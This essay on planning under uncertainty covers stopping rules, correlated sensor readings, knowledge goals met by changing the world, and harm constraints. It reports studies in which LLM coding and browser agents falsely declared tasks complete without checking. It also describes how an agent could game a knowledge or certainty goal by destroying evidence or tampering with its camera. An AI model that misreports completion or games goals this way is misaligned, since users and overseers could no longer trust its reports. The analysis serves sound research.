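The proof doesn't depend on how the robot picks its actions, so a planner can guess when it chooses actions as long as it doesn't guess when it checks the goal. SDR guesses this way, and Brafman and Shani prove that each plan that fails to reach the goal rules out at least one possible initial state. A version of SDR that tracks every possible state therefore succeeds after finitely many attempts, as long as it can always still reach a belief state that satisfies the goal.

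Such a route may not exist, even when the goal itself is easy to reach. In Brafman and Shani's example, the goal is to make a fact p true. The agent can't observe whether p is true, and its only action flips p's value. At every moment, either p is already true or one flip would make it true, but the belief state always contains both possibilities, so the agent can achieve the goal but can never believe that it has.

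The result carries over to a BDI agent if we treat its belief base as the set of all world states in which every entry is true. Deleting an entry enlarges this set and is always safe, but adding one shrinks it and is safe only if the entry is true. A plan that adds on(cup,desk) after opening the gripper has the same effect as an action model in which deliveries never fail. Accepting a colleague's message as fact amounts to using a sensor model in which that colleague is never wrong.

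### How the actual state drops out

In the earlier two-room problem, the robot believes the cup is in either the kitchen or the lounge, and D is the state with the cup on the desk. In each row of this table, the robot's belief state is {D} when it checks the goal, so it counts the goal as achieved.

| What happens | What was wrong | Where the cup is |
|---|---|---|
| The robot visits both rooms, but the cup was in the dishwasher all along | Starting set | Dishwasher |
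| The cup slips out of the gripper on the way from the kitchen, and the model doesn't include slips | Action model | Corridor |
| The robot brings the cup from the kitchen, and a colleague takes it while the robot checks the lounge | Action model | Colleague's office |
| The robot looks at the desk and mistakes a pen-holder for the cup | Sensor model | Lounge |
| The robot sees the cup at nine, a colleague washes it at ten, and a new order arrives at eleven | The belief state is two hours old | Sink |

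The proof relates the belief state to the world at the same moment, so the last row doesn't contradict it. The robot was right at nine, but by eleven it was still checking the order against its description of the desk from nine.

Observations can only remove states from the belief state, so a later look can expose one of these errors but can't repair it. Suppose the robot in the dishwasher example looks at the desk after visiting both rooms and sees no cup. No state in its belief state allows that observation, so the belief state becomes empty, which proves that at least one of the robot's assumptions was wrong. But the usual test checks whether the goal holds in every state in the set, and an empty set passes because it contains no state in which the goal fails. A program that doesn't first check for an empty set would therefore report success even though the robot saw no cup on the desk.

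A designer can repair the action model by adding the slip, so that any trip may end with the cup in the corridor. Visiting both rooms is then no longer enough, and the robot has to look at the desk before it can stop. If the model left out the slip, the robot could stop without looking, but its believed success would not guarantee a real one.

Other people are harder to model. Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, assume that no hidden outside event makes the planner's information false, meaning that the world changes more slowly than the planner plans and acts. They call this the standard assumption of most planners. Their "softbot", a program that carries out tasks on a UNIX computer, relaxes it by giving beliefs an expiry time. A cup robot could likewise let on(cup,desk) lapse after half an hour and look again before marking a new goal as achieved. This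 limits how old a belief can get, but a colleague can take the cup one minute after the robot looks. If the model allowed for that at every step, the robot could be sure the cup was on the desk only at the moment of looking, which may be all the owner needs for a delivery.

Golden and colleagues also deal with objects missing from the agent's list. After the softbot lists a directory with `ls -a`, it records each file and, separately, that it now knows every file there. A goal about all the files in a directory can then rest on that record instead of on the assumption that unlisted files don't exist. A robot that kept a similar record for drawers could not count "every object is in the bin" as achieved until it had looked inside them.

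Software agents also have sensors that can mislead them. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return on a shopping site. The researchers had arranged for a forged reply reporting success, and the agent declared the run finished without checking the order's status.

A wrong action model can ruin a plan even when the error is simple. In *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, Fang and Ke (2025) had language models steer a simulated two-jointed arm to a target. One planner, running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, succeeded in every run when the arm moved exactly as commanded, but in only 6 per cent when the researchers added the same offset to every command. Their own system, which first makes test movements to find out how the arm responds, succeeded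 in 80 per cent of runs with the offset. On GPT-4o, however, it succeeded in only 22 per cent, against 12 for the other planner. Test movements help only if the agent draws the right conclusion from them. The scores count failures of every kind, so they don't measure how often an agent wrongly believed it had reached the target.

### Stopping at 95 per cent

A robot that can't be certain can instead stop when its belief in the goal g reaches 0.95. Because the robot decides when to stop looking, like a researcher who keeps collecting data until the result comes out as hoped, it might seem that it would stop on lucky evidence and be wrong more than 5 per cent of the time.

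Under the robot's own model, this doesn't happen. Let h be the full record of actions and observations up to the moment when the robot declares success, and let H be the set of all such records. The robot's belief at that moment is P(g | h), which is at least 0.95 for every h in H. Each run contains at most one of these records, because the run ends there. Therefore

P(g and declares success) = Σₕ P(h) × P(g | h) ≥ 0.95 × Σₕ P(h) = 0.95 × P(declares success),

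where the sums run over H. Dividing both ends by P(declares success) gives

P(g | declares success) ≥ 0.95.

The proof uses P(g | h) without correcting for the stopping rule. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018) show in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* why no correction is needed. The data already determine whether the rule stops at that point, so learning that it stopped adds no information. The same is true of the robot's actions, because it chooses them using only its record.

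Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that the cup is on the desk. Its camera is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the cup is there, and its errors are independent. Each report of a cup then multiplies the odds by 9, and each report of an empty desk divides them by 9. The robot stops at a probability of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, so it needs two more reports of a cup than of an empty desk. The odds are then 81 to 1, a probability of 0.988.

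Now let the robot take as many pictures as it likes. If the cup is there, the reports of a cup will eventually lead by two. If the desk is empty, the chance that they ever do so is only (1/9)² = 1/81. Among the runs in which the robot declares success, the share in which it is right is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/81) = 0.988,

exactly the probability that it reports. In the remaining runs with an empty desk, the robot would take pictures for ever, so a real one needs a rule for giving up. Giving up doesn't count as declaring success, so the guarantee survives.

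The AgentSpeak closing plan has no such protection, because a single report of a cup triggers it. The probabilistic robot also takes into account pictures that contradict such a report.

The phrase "under its own model" covers the prior as well as the camera. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) discusses Jeffrey Rouder's simulation of 40,000 experiments, each stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis or after 25 samples. Rouder drew the true values from the same prior that he used in the analysis, and the calculated odds matched how often each hypothesis was true. The paper points out that most priors are chosen for convenience, in which case such a match means much less.

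The robot's prior of 0.5 may be a convenience too. If the cup is really on the desk in only one run in ten, the share of correct declarations falls to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/81) = 0.90.

The robot still reports 0.988. Its camera model and arithmetic are correct, but it now breaks the 95 per cent guarantee because it started from the wrong odds.

### Two pictures that count as one

Return to the case where the prior really is 0.5. After one report of a cup, the probability that the cup is there is 0.90. After a second, independent report, it is

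0.5 × 0.9² / (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1²) = 0.405 / 0.410 = 0.988.

But suppose that glare from a lamp can make an empty patch of desk look like a cup, or hide a cup that is there. If neither the lamp nor the robot moves, the second picture repeats whatever the first one showed. Once the first picture has shown a cup, the second is certain to show one too, with or without a cup on the desk. It provides no evidence, and the correct calculation is

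0.5 × 0.9 × 1 / (0.5 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 1) = 0.90.

A robot that treats the pictures as independent passes its threshold of 0.95 and stops, although the true figure is 0.90. One in ten of its declared successes is false, instead of one in 82. More pictures make the gap worse:

| Reports of a cup in a row | Robot's belief | True probability if every picture repeats the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
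| 2 | 0.988 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.9999999997 | 0.90 |

A programmer could easily miss this fault, because testing the camera on thousands of separate desks would show that it is right 90 per cent of the time, which matches the robot's model. The mistake is in the assumption about how two pictures of the same desk relate to each other.

The pictures don't have to be perfect copies for the threshold to fail. Suppose the second picture repeats the first with probability c and is otherwise independent. After two reports of a cup, the odds are

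9 × (0.9 + 0.1c) / (0.1 + 0.9c),

which reach 19 only if c is below about 0.38. If glare copies the first result more often than that, two reports are not enough.

In *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014) make the same point. They expect a robot that stands still in front of a static scene to learn nothing new after a handful of images. They explain that readings are independent only once we fix both the object and its surroundings, such as the lighting. In principle, a designer could include the surroundings in the world state, and the proof would then apply again, but Velez and colleagues consider such a detailed model impractical. Their robot, which looks for doors and signs, instead learns how strongly readings from nearby positions depend on each other. It then weighs the extra travel needed to reach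 a better viewpoint against the consequences of a wrong decision. A cup robot could likewise take its second picture from the other side of the desk.

### Planning on the most likely state and trusting learned perception

Tracking every possibility takes a lot of computation, so a designer may have the robot act as if the most likely state were the real one. This does little harm if the robot uses that state only to choose its next action. The robot may make unnecessary trips or never reach its threshold, but it still stops only when its full belief reaches 0.95.

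The guarantee disappears if the robot also checks the goal in the most likely state. Suppose it gives the desk a probability of 0.3 and seven other places 0.1 each. The desk is the most likely place, so the robot stops, even though it believes there is a 0.7 probability that it has failed. Updating the belief with the simplified model also removes the guarantee. If the robot replaces "the delivery works nine times in ten" with "the delivery works", it becomes certain that it has delivered the cup as soon as it opens the gripper, and no threshold can prevent a false success.

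Learned perception causes trouble when it is overconfident. If a vision model's stated accuracy is 99 per cent but its real accuracy is 90 per cent, a robot that starts from a belief of 0.5 passes its threshold after a single report of a cup. The true probability is 0.90, the same as in the glare example, although here there is no glare. The proof that the robot is right at least 95 per cent of the time still holds within the robot's model, but that model assumes more accurate perception than the robot has. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the performance of their vision-language models limits the whole system's success.

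A threshold also tends to select the moments when perception is most overconfident. Suppose a vision model's probability estimates are too high for some pictures and too low for others, but right on average. A robot that stops at the first estimate above 0.95 will often stop on one that is too high. Looking again after each low estimate makes a false success more likely, although the extra pictures would help a robot that combined them correctly.

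Current agents can badly misjudge their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents for their probability of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22 per cent of the time predicted a 77 per cent success rate. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than those made in a standard review afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. The agents had more evidence during the review, so they evidently used it poorly. Instructing them to look for bugs produced the best-calibrated estimates.

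### Declared and actual completion

Agents built on language models often have no explicit belief state for researchers to inspect. Researchers can instead compare an agent's declaration that it has finished with an independent check of the result.

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra, on 30 simulated robot tasks, such as building a house from a picture and finding a fake coin with a balance. The tests covered 13 ways of controlling the robot. An episode ended only when the agent declared completion, gave up or ran out of time, even if the robot had already reached the goal. A separate program scored the physical outcome and never showed the agent the score.

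*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, with three attempts at each. When an agent ended an attempt, it could report either success or failure, and a hidden program checked the outcome. The "reference harness" in the table is the researchers' own software for connecting a model to the robot.

| Study | Agent | Success claims that were false | Failed runs that ended in a success claim |
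|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 26.0% | 82.1% |
| Bai and colleagues | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 21.8% | 70.9% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 57 (5%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Lyu and colleagues | Reference harness, Opus 5 | 13 of 49 (27%) | 13 of 38 (34%) |
| Lyu and colleagues | Claude Code, Opus 5 | 11 of 41 (27%) | 11 of 41 (27%) |

An agent that met the 95 per cent guarantee would have at most 5 per cent in the column for false claims. Only GPT-6 Astra in the study by Lyu and colleagues comes close, and 57 claims are too few to estimate its rate precisely. The same model made false claims about four times as often in the tasks of Bai and colleagues, so the rate depends on the task and the interface as well as the model. The last column is harder to compare across studies because many of the failed Opus 5 attempts hit a limit on time or tool use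 before the agent made any claim.

In most of the false claims that Bai and colleagues recorded, the agent already had images showing the failure, so better cameras would not have prevented them. For 23 of the tasks, they gave a fresh model only the final images that the agent had received. The fresh model recognised the failure in 70 per cent of Claude Code's false claims and 81 per cent of Codex's. For Codex, this judge was the same underlying model in a new session. The agents had usually declared completion without looking again, as Codex did in 92 per cent of its false claims. On a real robot, a program written by Claude Code placed three dominoes and wrongly declared the task complete without checking the spacing, in effect treating its action model as certain.

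Checking each grasp and placement helped little. The share of failed episodes in which the agent claimed completion fell from 87.5 to 81.2 per cent when the system reported failed actions to the agent, and to 75 per cent when it also retried them. With 60 episodes per condition, these shares are about 14 of 16, 13 of 16 and 15 of 20 failures, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The task can also fail when every action succeeds, for instance when the robot puts the wrong cup on the desk.

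The errors these studies measure are not evidence of tampering. Neither study reports an agent altering a camera, a record or the scoring program to make a failure look like a success. The scoring programs did not use the agents' claims, so a false claim could not improve the result. An agent's choice criterion determines whether it could have a reason to cause such an error, and these experiments didn't test that criterion.

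An agent that falsely reports success may not always believe it succeeded. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 20 models through 1,000 simulated household episodes and compared each final report with the hidden world state. In the ten models they analysed most closely, between 65 and 88 per cent of false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress towards the goal. The researchers suggest that the agent may have misjudged the situation, or may use the report as a default way to end an episode, whatever it has seen, but they can't tell which from their data.

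An agent's claim of success is more reliable when something other than the agent checks the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied simulated customer-service conversations with somewhat older models. The agent falsely claimed success in 45 per cent of failed airline conversations and 47 per cent of failed retail ones. In telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result, the figure was 3 per cent. The telecom tasks also differed in other ways, so the check may not explain the whole gap.

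*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) gives a more direct comparison, using 56 trials of a placement task in which the system was working normally. Accepting the agent's report produced a false completion in 21 of them. In six of those, the agent had read the target location, found nothing there and reported that it was done anyway. Checking the state of the system when the report arrived reduced false completions to one.

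## Can a goal to find something out be met by changing it?

A false success usually starts with a false, outdated or missing belief, but a knowledge goal, a goal to find out whether something is true or what value it has, can produce one even when all the agent's beliefs are true and current. Suppose a robot's owner asks it whether there is a cup on the desk. The robot can look at the desk, or it can sweep the desk clear with its arm without looking. Either way, it then knows whether there is a cup on the desk, and after the sweep it can truthfully answer no. But the owner asked about the desk as it was before the robot touched it, and the sweep destroyed the evidence.

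Golden gives a software example in *Leap Before You Look* (1998). A user asks a softbot on a UNIX computer to find the file aips.tex. The command `ls /papers` lists the file only if it is in that directory. A planner that must make an action's conditions true in advance would therefore try to move aips.tex into /papers first, so that the listing is sure to show it. The softbot would then know where the file is, but Golden objects that the move "misses the point if the goal is to find" the file.

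A program can also gain knowledge by deleting things. Golden and colleagues note that a program that deletes every file in a directory has complete information about the directory's contents, whatever it knew before. Likewise, an order to print every file in the directory is satisfied once the directory is empty.

### Observing a fact and forcing it

Goldman and Boddy (1996), in *Expressive Planning and Explicit Knowledge*, describe observing φ as an action after which the agent knows φ if φ is true and knows ¬φ if φ is false. But an agent can also come to know φ without observing anything, by taking an action that makes φ true in every possible outcome. For example, a robot that drives towards a wall, far enough to reach it from any possible starting position, then knows that it is at the wall, though it never learns where it started.

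After the robot looks at the desk, its belief depends on whether the cup was there. Sweeping the desk clear leaves it with the same belief either way, so that belief carries no information about whether the cup was there.

Changing the world to make a fact known is often sensible. If the robot needs to know its position to plan the next trip, driving to the wall works as well as measuring. Likewise, dunking every package in the bomb puzzle is enough to make the bomb harmless. But an investigator who had to find out which package held the bomb would need to inspect the packages.

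The two kinds of request differ in the time they refer to. Golden (1999), in *Acting on information*, argues that goals about information are inherently temporal. Whoever sets one has to specify both when the agent should sample the value and when the answer is due. The owner's question about the cup referred to the desk at the time of asking. If the robot's stopping test is whether it knows what is on the desk *now*, the test doesn't match the goal, and the robot can pass it by sweeping the desk.

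The planner PKS has a stopping test like this. In the version that Petrick and Bacchus first described, a goal can include the query K_w(α), which succeeds if the agent knows α or knows ¬α when the plan ends. Their example actions include `inspect`, after which the agent knows whether an object is broken, and `drop`, which breaks any object that the agent knows to be fragile. Both actions would satisfy K_w(broken(vase)) for a fragile vase in the robot's gripper. The planner can't use `drop` here because of an unrelated precondition, that the agent must already know the object isn't broken. Without that precondition, the planner could meet the goal by dropping the vase and breaking it.

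### Marking causes, observations and goals

Languages designed for softbots deal with the problem by labelling effects and goals. UWL, which Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues (1992) introduced in *An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information*, marks an effect `cause` if it changes the world and `observe` if it only provides information about it. For example, `ls` observes which files are in a directory. Compressing a file changes its length to a value the softbot doesn't know, so the planner XII lists "length unknown" as a `cause` effect of `compress`.

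XII also labels what an action needs. Before running `ls`, it has to *satisfy* the condition that the directory is readable and *find out* the directory's path. The distinction matters because a program may reasonably change a directory's permissions to make it readable, but it needs to learn what the path is.

XII's successor, PUCCINI, uses SADL, a language from *Representing Sensing Actions* (Golden and Weld, 1996). The label on a SADL goal specifies which time the goal refers to and whether the agent may interfere. In the table, P is "the cup is on the desk" and tv is a variable for P's truth value.

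| Goal | What it requires | Does a blind sweep meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| satisfy(P) | At the end, the agent knows that P is true | No, because it makes P false |
| satisfy(P, tv) | At the end, the agent knows whether P is true | Yes |
| initially(P, tv) | At the end, the agent knows whether P was true when it received the goal | No |
| hands-off(P) | The agent never changes P | No, if there was a cup to sweep away |

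Golden requires the softbot to know that P is true for satisfy(P), because a softbot has very incomplete information and P might be true without its knowing. Without this requirement, he writes, the planner would not be "sound", meaning it could declare success without having achieved the goal.

He reads `satisfy(P, tv)` as an instruction to find out whether P is true. But `satisfy` accepts any means of reaching the goal, so by his definition an action that forces P to a known value should also work. Requiring the agent to know P's value at the end keeps it from relying on luck, but still lets it change P instead of finding out whether P was true.

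The label `initially` prevents a robot from meeting a goal to find something out by changing it. Suppose the goal is to learn whether a desk held a cup at the start. If the robot sweeps the desk before looking, the desk will be clear either way, so a later picture can't show whether the cup was there. As Golden puts it, changing P only obscures its initial value. Once the robot has looked, it may move the cup freely, because the goal is only to know the old value, and the robot already knows it.

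A planner can combine the two labels:

```
initially(on(cup,desk), v)  and  satisfy(on(cup,desk), v)
```

Both goals use the same variable v, so the cup must end up where it started. If the robot has to wipe the desk, it first looks and records whether the cup is there. It may then lift the cup off, wipe underneath and put it back. With hands-off(on(cup,desk)), it would have to wipe around the cup.

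The combination also lets a user refer to something by a property that the agent is about to change. Golden's example is an order to find the file currently called paper.tex and rename it kr.tex. With `satisfy` alone, the user would have to ask for one file that has both names at the end.

Golden's later language, ADLIM, builds the time into the form of the goal. In a goal A → B, A refers to the world before the plan and B to the world after it. One of his examples is a file listing everyone who has sent the user a message with "MAKE MONEY FAST" in the subject line. The agent can't shorten the list by deleting the messages, because A refers to the messages received before the plan started. But it can list every address from which the user has ever received email, since the arrow requires only that these senders be in the file. Golden therefore adds a strict version that requires the file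 to contain these senders and nobody else.

### Why a check afterwards has to be an observation

Many planners require an agent to know in advance that an action will have the effect it wants. Golden illustrates the problem with a safe. An agent that must know the combination before it dials can't find out whether the combination is 31-24-15 by dialling that number. PUCCINI drops the requirement, so the agent may dial and see whether the safe opens. Opening the door doesn't change the combination, so the method works for an `initially` goal too.

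The agent still has to check what it assumed. Suppose the softbot wants to compress aips.tex and runs `compress /papers/*`, which compresses every file in that directory. This works only if aips.tex is in /papers. Before running the command, the softbot can make sure of that by looking or by moving the file there. Moving the file afterwards doesn't help, because if it wasn't in /papers when the command ran, it is still uncompressed.

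The planner records its commitment to check an assumption as a "verification link", which contains the action that relied on the assumption, the assumption itself, the later action that will check it, and the effect of that later action that does the checking. Golden requires this effect to be an observation, because only observations give information about the past. The planner must also keep its own actions from changing the fact in the meantime. If the softbot moved aips.tex into /papers after compressing the other files and then ran `ls`, the listing would be accurate but would wrongly seem to confirm the assumption.

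Sometimes running an action can test the assumption it depends on. The command `finger map` returns details of the user whose login name is "map", if there is one. A softbot that had to confirm that this user exists before running the command would be stuck, because it would need to know about the user before it could ask. It could add the assumption that the user exists to its knowledge base, but Golden warns that it would then wrongly believe it already knew the answer. PUCCINI runs the command and uses the result to determine whether the user exists.

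In Golden's tests on ten typical softbot tasks, PUCCINI solved all of them with verification links. It solved eight when an action could check its own assumption but no later action could, and two without any verification links. One task that needed a later check was to print a document in colour and report the status of the job. The print command gives no information about the job it creates, so the softbot must check the queue with a separate command. Golden concedes that the comparison without links is not entirely fair, because he wrote the descriptions of actions like `ls` and `finger` with links in mind. The tests also measured which tasks the planner could solve and how long it took, not how often it would otherwise have met a goal to find something out by changing it.

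An agent may have to change one thing to find out about another. In Petrick and Bacchus (2004), *Extending the Knowledge-Based Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information and Sensing*, an agent has a bottle of liquid that may be poisonous and a lawn that it knows is alive. It pours some of the liquid on the lawn and then checks whether the lawn is dead, which it will be only if the liquid is poisonous. The new version of PKS makes this inference by working backwards through the plan from what the agent observes. The agent has to know that the lawn was alive at the start, because otherwise it couldn't conclude from a dead lawn that the liquid is poisonous.

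Pouring the liquid may kill the lawn, but it doesn't change the rest of the liquid, so the agent gets a real answer. A rule against changing anything would forbid this experiment and most others. A rule against changing the liquid's properties would allow it, and an owner who cares about the lawn can add a rule to protect that too.

### Rules about damage and mess

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, were concerned with a wider problem, that an agent can carry out an order and do harm on the way. Their softbot is told to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and does it by deleting irreplaceable files. They propose two constraints. If an agent obeys **dont-disturb(C)**, it never makes C false at any point in the plan. Under **restore(C)**, it may make C false for a while but should repair the damage by the end. In symbols,

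dont-disturb(C): if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ for every step j

restore(C): if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

W₀ is the description of the world at the start, Wⱼ the description after step j, and Wₙ the description at the end. G is the goal, and θ replaces any variables in C with particular objects. Neither constraint requires the agent to fix problems that already existed, so it doesn't have to close a drawer that was open when it received the order.

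They rank dont-disturb above the user's orders, and the user's orders above restore. Suppose the owner asks whether there is a cup in a sealed parcel, and the robot can find out only by cutting the seal. The robot must refuse under dont-disturb(sealed(parcel)), but under restore(sealed(parcel)) it opens the parcel, answers the question and reseals it if it can. The formula for restore allows a mess to remain only when the goal itself requires it, and knowing whether there is a cup doesn't require the seal to stay broken. The planning procedure is more lenient, because it drops any cleanup goal it can't achieve.

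That procedure can also leave an avoidable mess. It plans for the order without considering tidiness, then adds steps to clean up. If the robot happens to choose the knife when it could have shone a light through the parcel, it won't reconsider. Weld and Etzioni accept this because checking every alternative could take a very long time and most actions in the settings they studied are easy to reverse.

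To protect a fact in both directions, they suggest a constraint that looks like a contradiction:

dont-disturb(on(cup,desk) ∧ ¬on(cup,desk))

They read it as an order never to change whether the cup is on the desk, which makes it the same as hands-off. This reading works only if the definition applies to each half of the contradiction separately. The whole contradiction, treated as a single condition, would never restrict anything, because no description of a possible world implies it.

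These constraints have a gap for knowledge goals, because Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent starts with complete and correct information, and an agent with a knowledge goal lacks the fact in question. If W₀ contains only what the robot knows, it implies neither that the cup is on the desk nor that it isn't, so neither half of the constraint applies and the robot may sweep. The planning procedure for dont-disturb is safer than the definition here. It rules out any action that could violate the constraint unless the planner can show that the action's effect was already true, which the robot can't do for a desk it hasn't seen. The procedure for restore lacks this protection, since it adds a cleanup goal only for conditions that were true at the start. SADL's combination of `initially` and `satisfy` closes the gap by requiring the robot to find out the old value before it can count it as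 restored.

### A reward for being certain

The same shortcut appears in planners that work with probabilities. In an ordinary POMDP, the reward depends on the world state, so taking a picture has no value unless it affects a later action. That is a problem for a robot whose whole job is to inspect things. In 2010, Araya-López and colleagues proposed an extension in which the reward can also depend on the belief state, so a designer can reward low uncertainty directly.

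A common measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H(b) = −Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s),

which is 0 if the agent is certain and 1 bit if it is evenly split between two states. Suppose the reward at the end is −H(b), and the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that the cup is on the desk. If it does nothing, its uncertainty remains 1 bit. If it takes a picture with a camera that errs 5 per cent of the time in each direction, it ends up giving a probability of 0.95 to whichever answer the camera reports. The entropy is then

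−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.286 bits.

If the robot sweeps the desk with an arm that never misses, it is certain that no cup is there, and the entropy is 0, so sweeping beats looking. With a perfect camera the two would tie, and any small difference in action cost would decide between them. Even if the arm removes a cup only nine times in ten, the chance that one remains is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the robot is still exactly as certain as it would be with the picture.

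This happens even though the robot's model is correct and its beliefs are accurate. The reward is for certainty about the state at the end, which the robot can increase by observing the state or by making it more predictable. If the robot collected the reward at every step and colleagues kept moving cups around, locking the door might also increase its reward.

In a POMDP, a designer can get the effect of `initially` by rewarding certainty about the starting state. Each state becomes a pair (s₀, sₜ), where s₀ records how the desk was at the start and sₜ records how it is now. Because s₀ never changes, the robot can reduce its uncertainty about s₀ only by getting evidence.

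| What the robot does | Uncertainty about the desk now | Uncertainty about the desk at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Looks | 0.286 bits | 0.286 bits |
| Sweeps without looking | 0 | 1 bit |
| Looks, then sweeps | 0 | 0.286 bits |

With the original reward, the robot gains by sweeping even after it has looked. With the revised reward, sweeping adds nothing, so even a small penalty for moving the arm prevents it. If the arm has a sensor that registers the weight of a cup, a sweep can still be informative, and the robot will choose it when its penalty is smaller than the penalty for taking a picture. An owner who wants the cup left where it is needs a separate penalty for moving the cup, or a strict constraint such as hands-off.

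The pairs make planning harder because a problem with n states can grow to n² states. A designer may be able to keep only the part of the starting state that the question is about, which here is a single yes or no. The original reward is right when the user wants certainty about the present, as with the robot that drives to the wall to find out its position.

### Where the labels can fail

The remedies rely on the programmer to label each action's effects correctly. Suppose the programmer marks "ask Ann whether the cup is on the desk" as an observation. Ann, wanting to be helpful, puts the cup on the desk and answers yes. Asking her has caused the fact it was supposed to report, but the action's description contains only `observe`, so the planner closes the `initially` goal with the wrong value. To fix this, the programmer would have to specify that asking Ann may change where the cup is,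 and the planner would then have to look before asking.

Correct labels don't protect against changes that other people make. If a colleague removes the cup after the owner asks about it but before the robot takes its picture, the robot will report that the desk was empty when the owner asked. Petrick and Bacchus state that their backward reasoning assumes only the agent's actions change the world. In the lawn example, a neighbour's weedkiller could kill the grass and make the liquid look poisonous.

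An `observe` label also assumes that the report is true. Golden describes the softbot's information as incomplete but correct, and the first version of PKS also assumes that whatever the agent knows is true. In *Acting on information*, Golden points out that the label on `ls` also covers the wrapper, a separate program that turns the text `ls` prints into entries in the knowledge base. If the wrapper misreads a file name, the planner records a false fact as an observation, and that fact satisfies an `initially` goal. Neither `initially` nor a hands-off rule for the cup forbids changes to the camera or the wrapper, so an agent that could alter either might still choose its own answer without touching the cup.

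## Would a planner that seeks a belief choose to deceive itself?

Suppose a robot's goal is to believe, with a probability of at least 0.95, that a cup is on the desk, and it could tape a picture of a cup over its own camera. If it remembers taping up the picture and allows for that when it updates its beliefs, the trick won't help it reach the goal, because what the camera shows afterward won't make it any more confident that the cup is on the desk.

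People who want to believe something face the same difficulty. Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, considers someone who wants to believe that his colleagues like him, whether or not they do. He could ask a loyal friend to tell him if he is popular and otherwise keep quiet, but then he would infer from the friend's silence that he isn't. Salow argues that nobody can knowingly bias an inquiry, because knowing about the bias cancels its effect. The same is true of a robot that asks Ann to send a message only if she sees a cup. If it updates correctly, it treats her silence as evidence that the desk is empty.

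### The average belief after a plan

Let g be the condition that the cup is on the desk at the end. Let π be a plan, including its instructions for what to do after each observation, and let h be a full record of the robot's actions and observations. If the robot keeps the whole record and updates by Bayes' rule, its final belief in g is P(g | h, π). In a POMDP, the average belief after a single picture equals the robot's earlier prediction, and the same holds for a whole plan. The average over all possible records is

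Σₕ P(h | π) × P(g | h, π) = Σₕ P(g and h | π) = P(g | π).

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability, and the second adds up the probabilities of all the ways g can come about. So the robot's expected belief in g after a plan equals the probability, under its current model, that the plan makes g true. This also holds for plans that interfere with the camera, because taping up a picture is an action in the record like any other.

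A single observation can still change a belief a lot. In *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) give the example of a coin that is either fair or has an unknown bias. After five heads in a row, the probability that it has an unknown bias has risen from 0.50 to 0.84. A sixth head, which has a probability of 0.80, would raise it to 0.90, and a tail would lower it to 0.60. A head is more likely, but a tail would change the probability more, so the expected value after the next toss is still 0.84. Metodiev and colleagues also prove that, apart from differences on outcomes of probability zero, only Bayes' rule keeps the expected probability equal to the current one for every event that the observer might learn about.

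The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the identity its name and illustrates a violation of it with witch trials. If the accused woman fled, judges took that as proof of her guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had detained her. A judge who becomes more certain of her guilt either way is not learning from what she does.

### How often a plan can reach the threshold

The average limits how often a robot can reach a high belief. Let q be the probability that the final belief is at least τ. Those runs alone contribute at least τ × q to the average, and the other runs can't contribute less than 0. Therefore

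τ × q ≤ P(g | π), and so q ≤ P(g | π) / τ.

If the robot only looks at the desk, g keeps its initial probability, P(g). With P(g) = 0.5 and τ = 0.95, looking succeeds in at most 0.5 / 0.95 = 52.6 per cent of runs. The robot can't exceed this limit by choosing its angles or by taking pictures until its belief in g reaches τ.

Salow discusses a stopping rule that only seems to get round the limit. Someone who knows that a coin is either fair or biased towards heads tosses it until heads are ahead, which is bound to happen eventually. But a lead for heads doesn't always favour bias, since 50 heads and 49 tails is better evidence that the coin is fair than that it is biased.

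*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that the limit can be reached. In its example, a judge initially thinks a defendant has a 0.3 probability of being guilty, and she convicts if that probability rises to 0.5. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the full result. A perfect investigation would lead to a conviction in 30 per cent of cases. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. The judge then convicts in 60 per cent of cases, which is the limit of 0.3 / 0.5, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

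The robot's equivalent is a camera that reports a cup whenever there is one, and also on 1 in 19 empty desks. Such a report raises the belief from 0.5 to exactly 0.95, and the robot gets one 52.6 per cent of the time. With a perfect camera, it would reach 0.95 only 50 per cent of the time. A planner that ranks plans by their chance of passing the threshold therefore ranks the worse camera slightly higher. The belief of 0.95 is correct, so the robot hasn't deceived itself, but it has chosen to learn less than it could. The possible gain is much larger at a low threshold like the judge's, which is a reason to set the threshold high.

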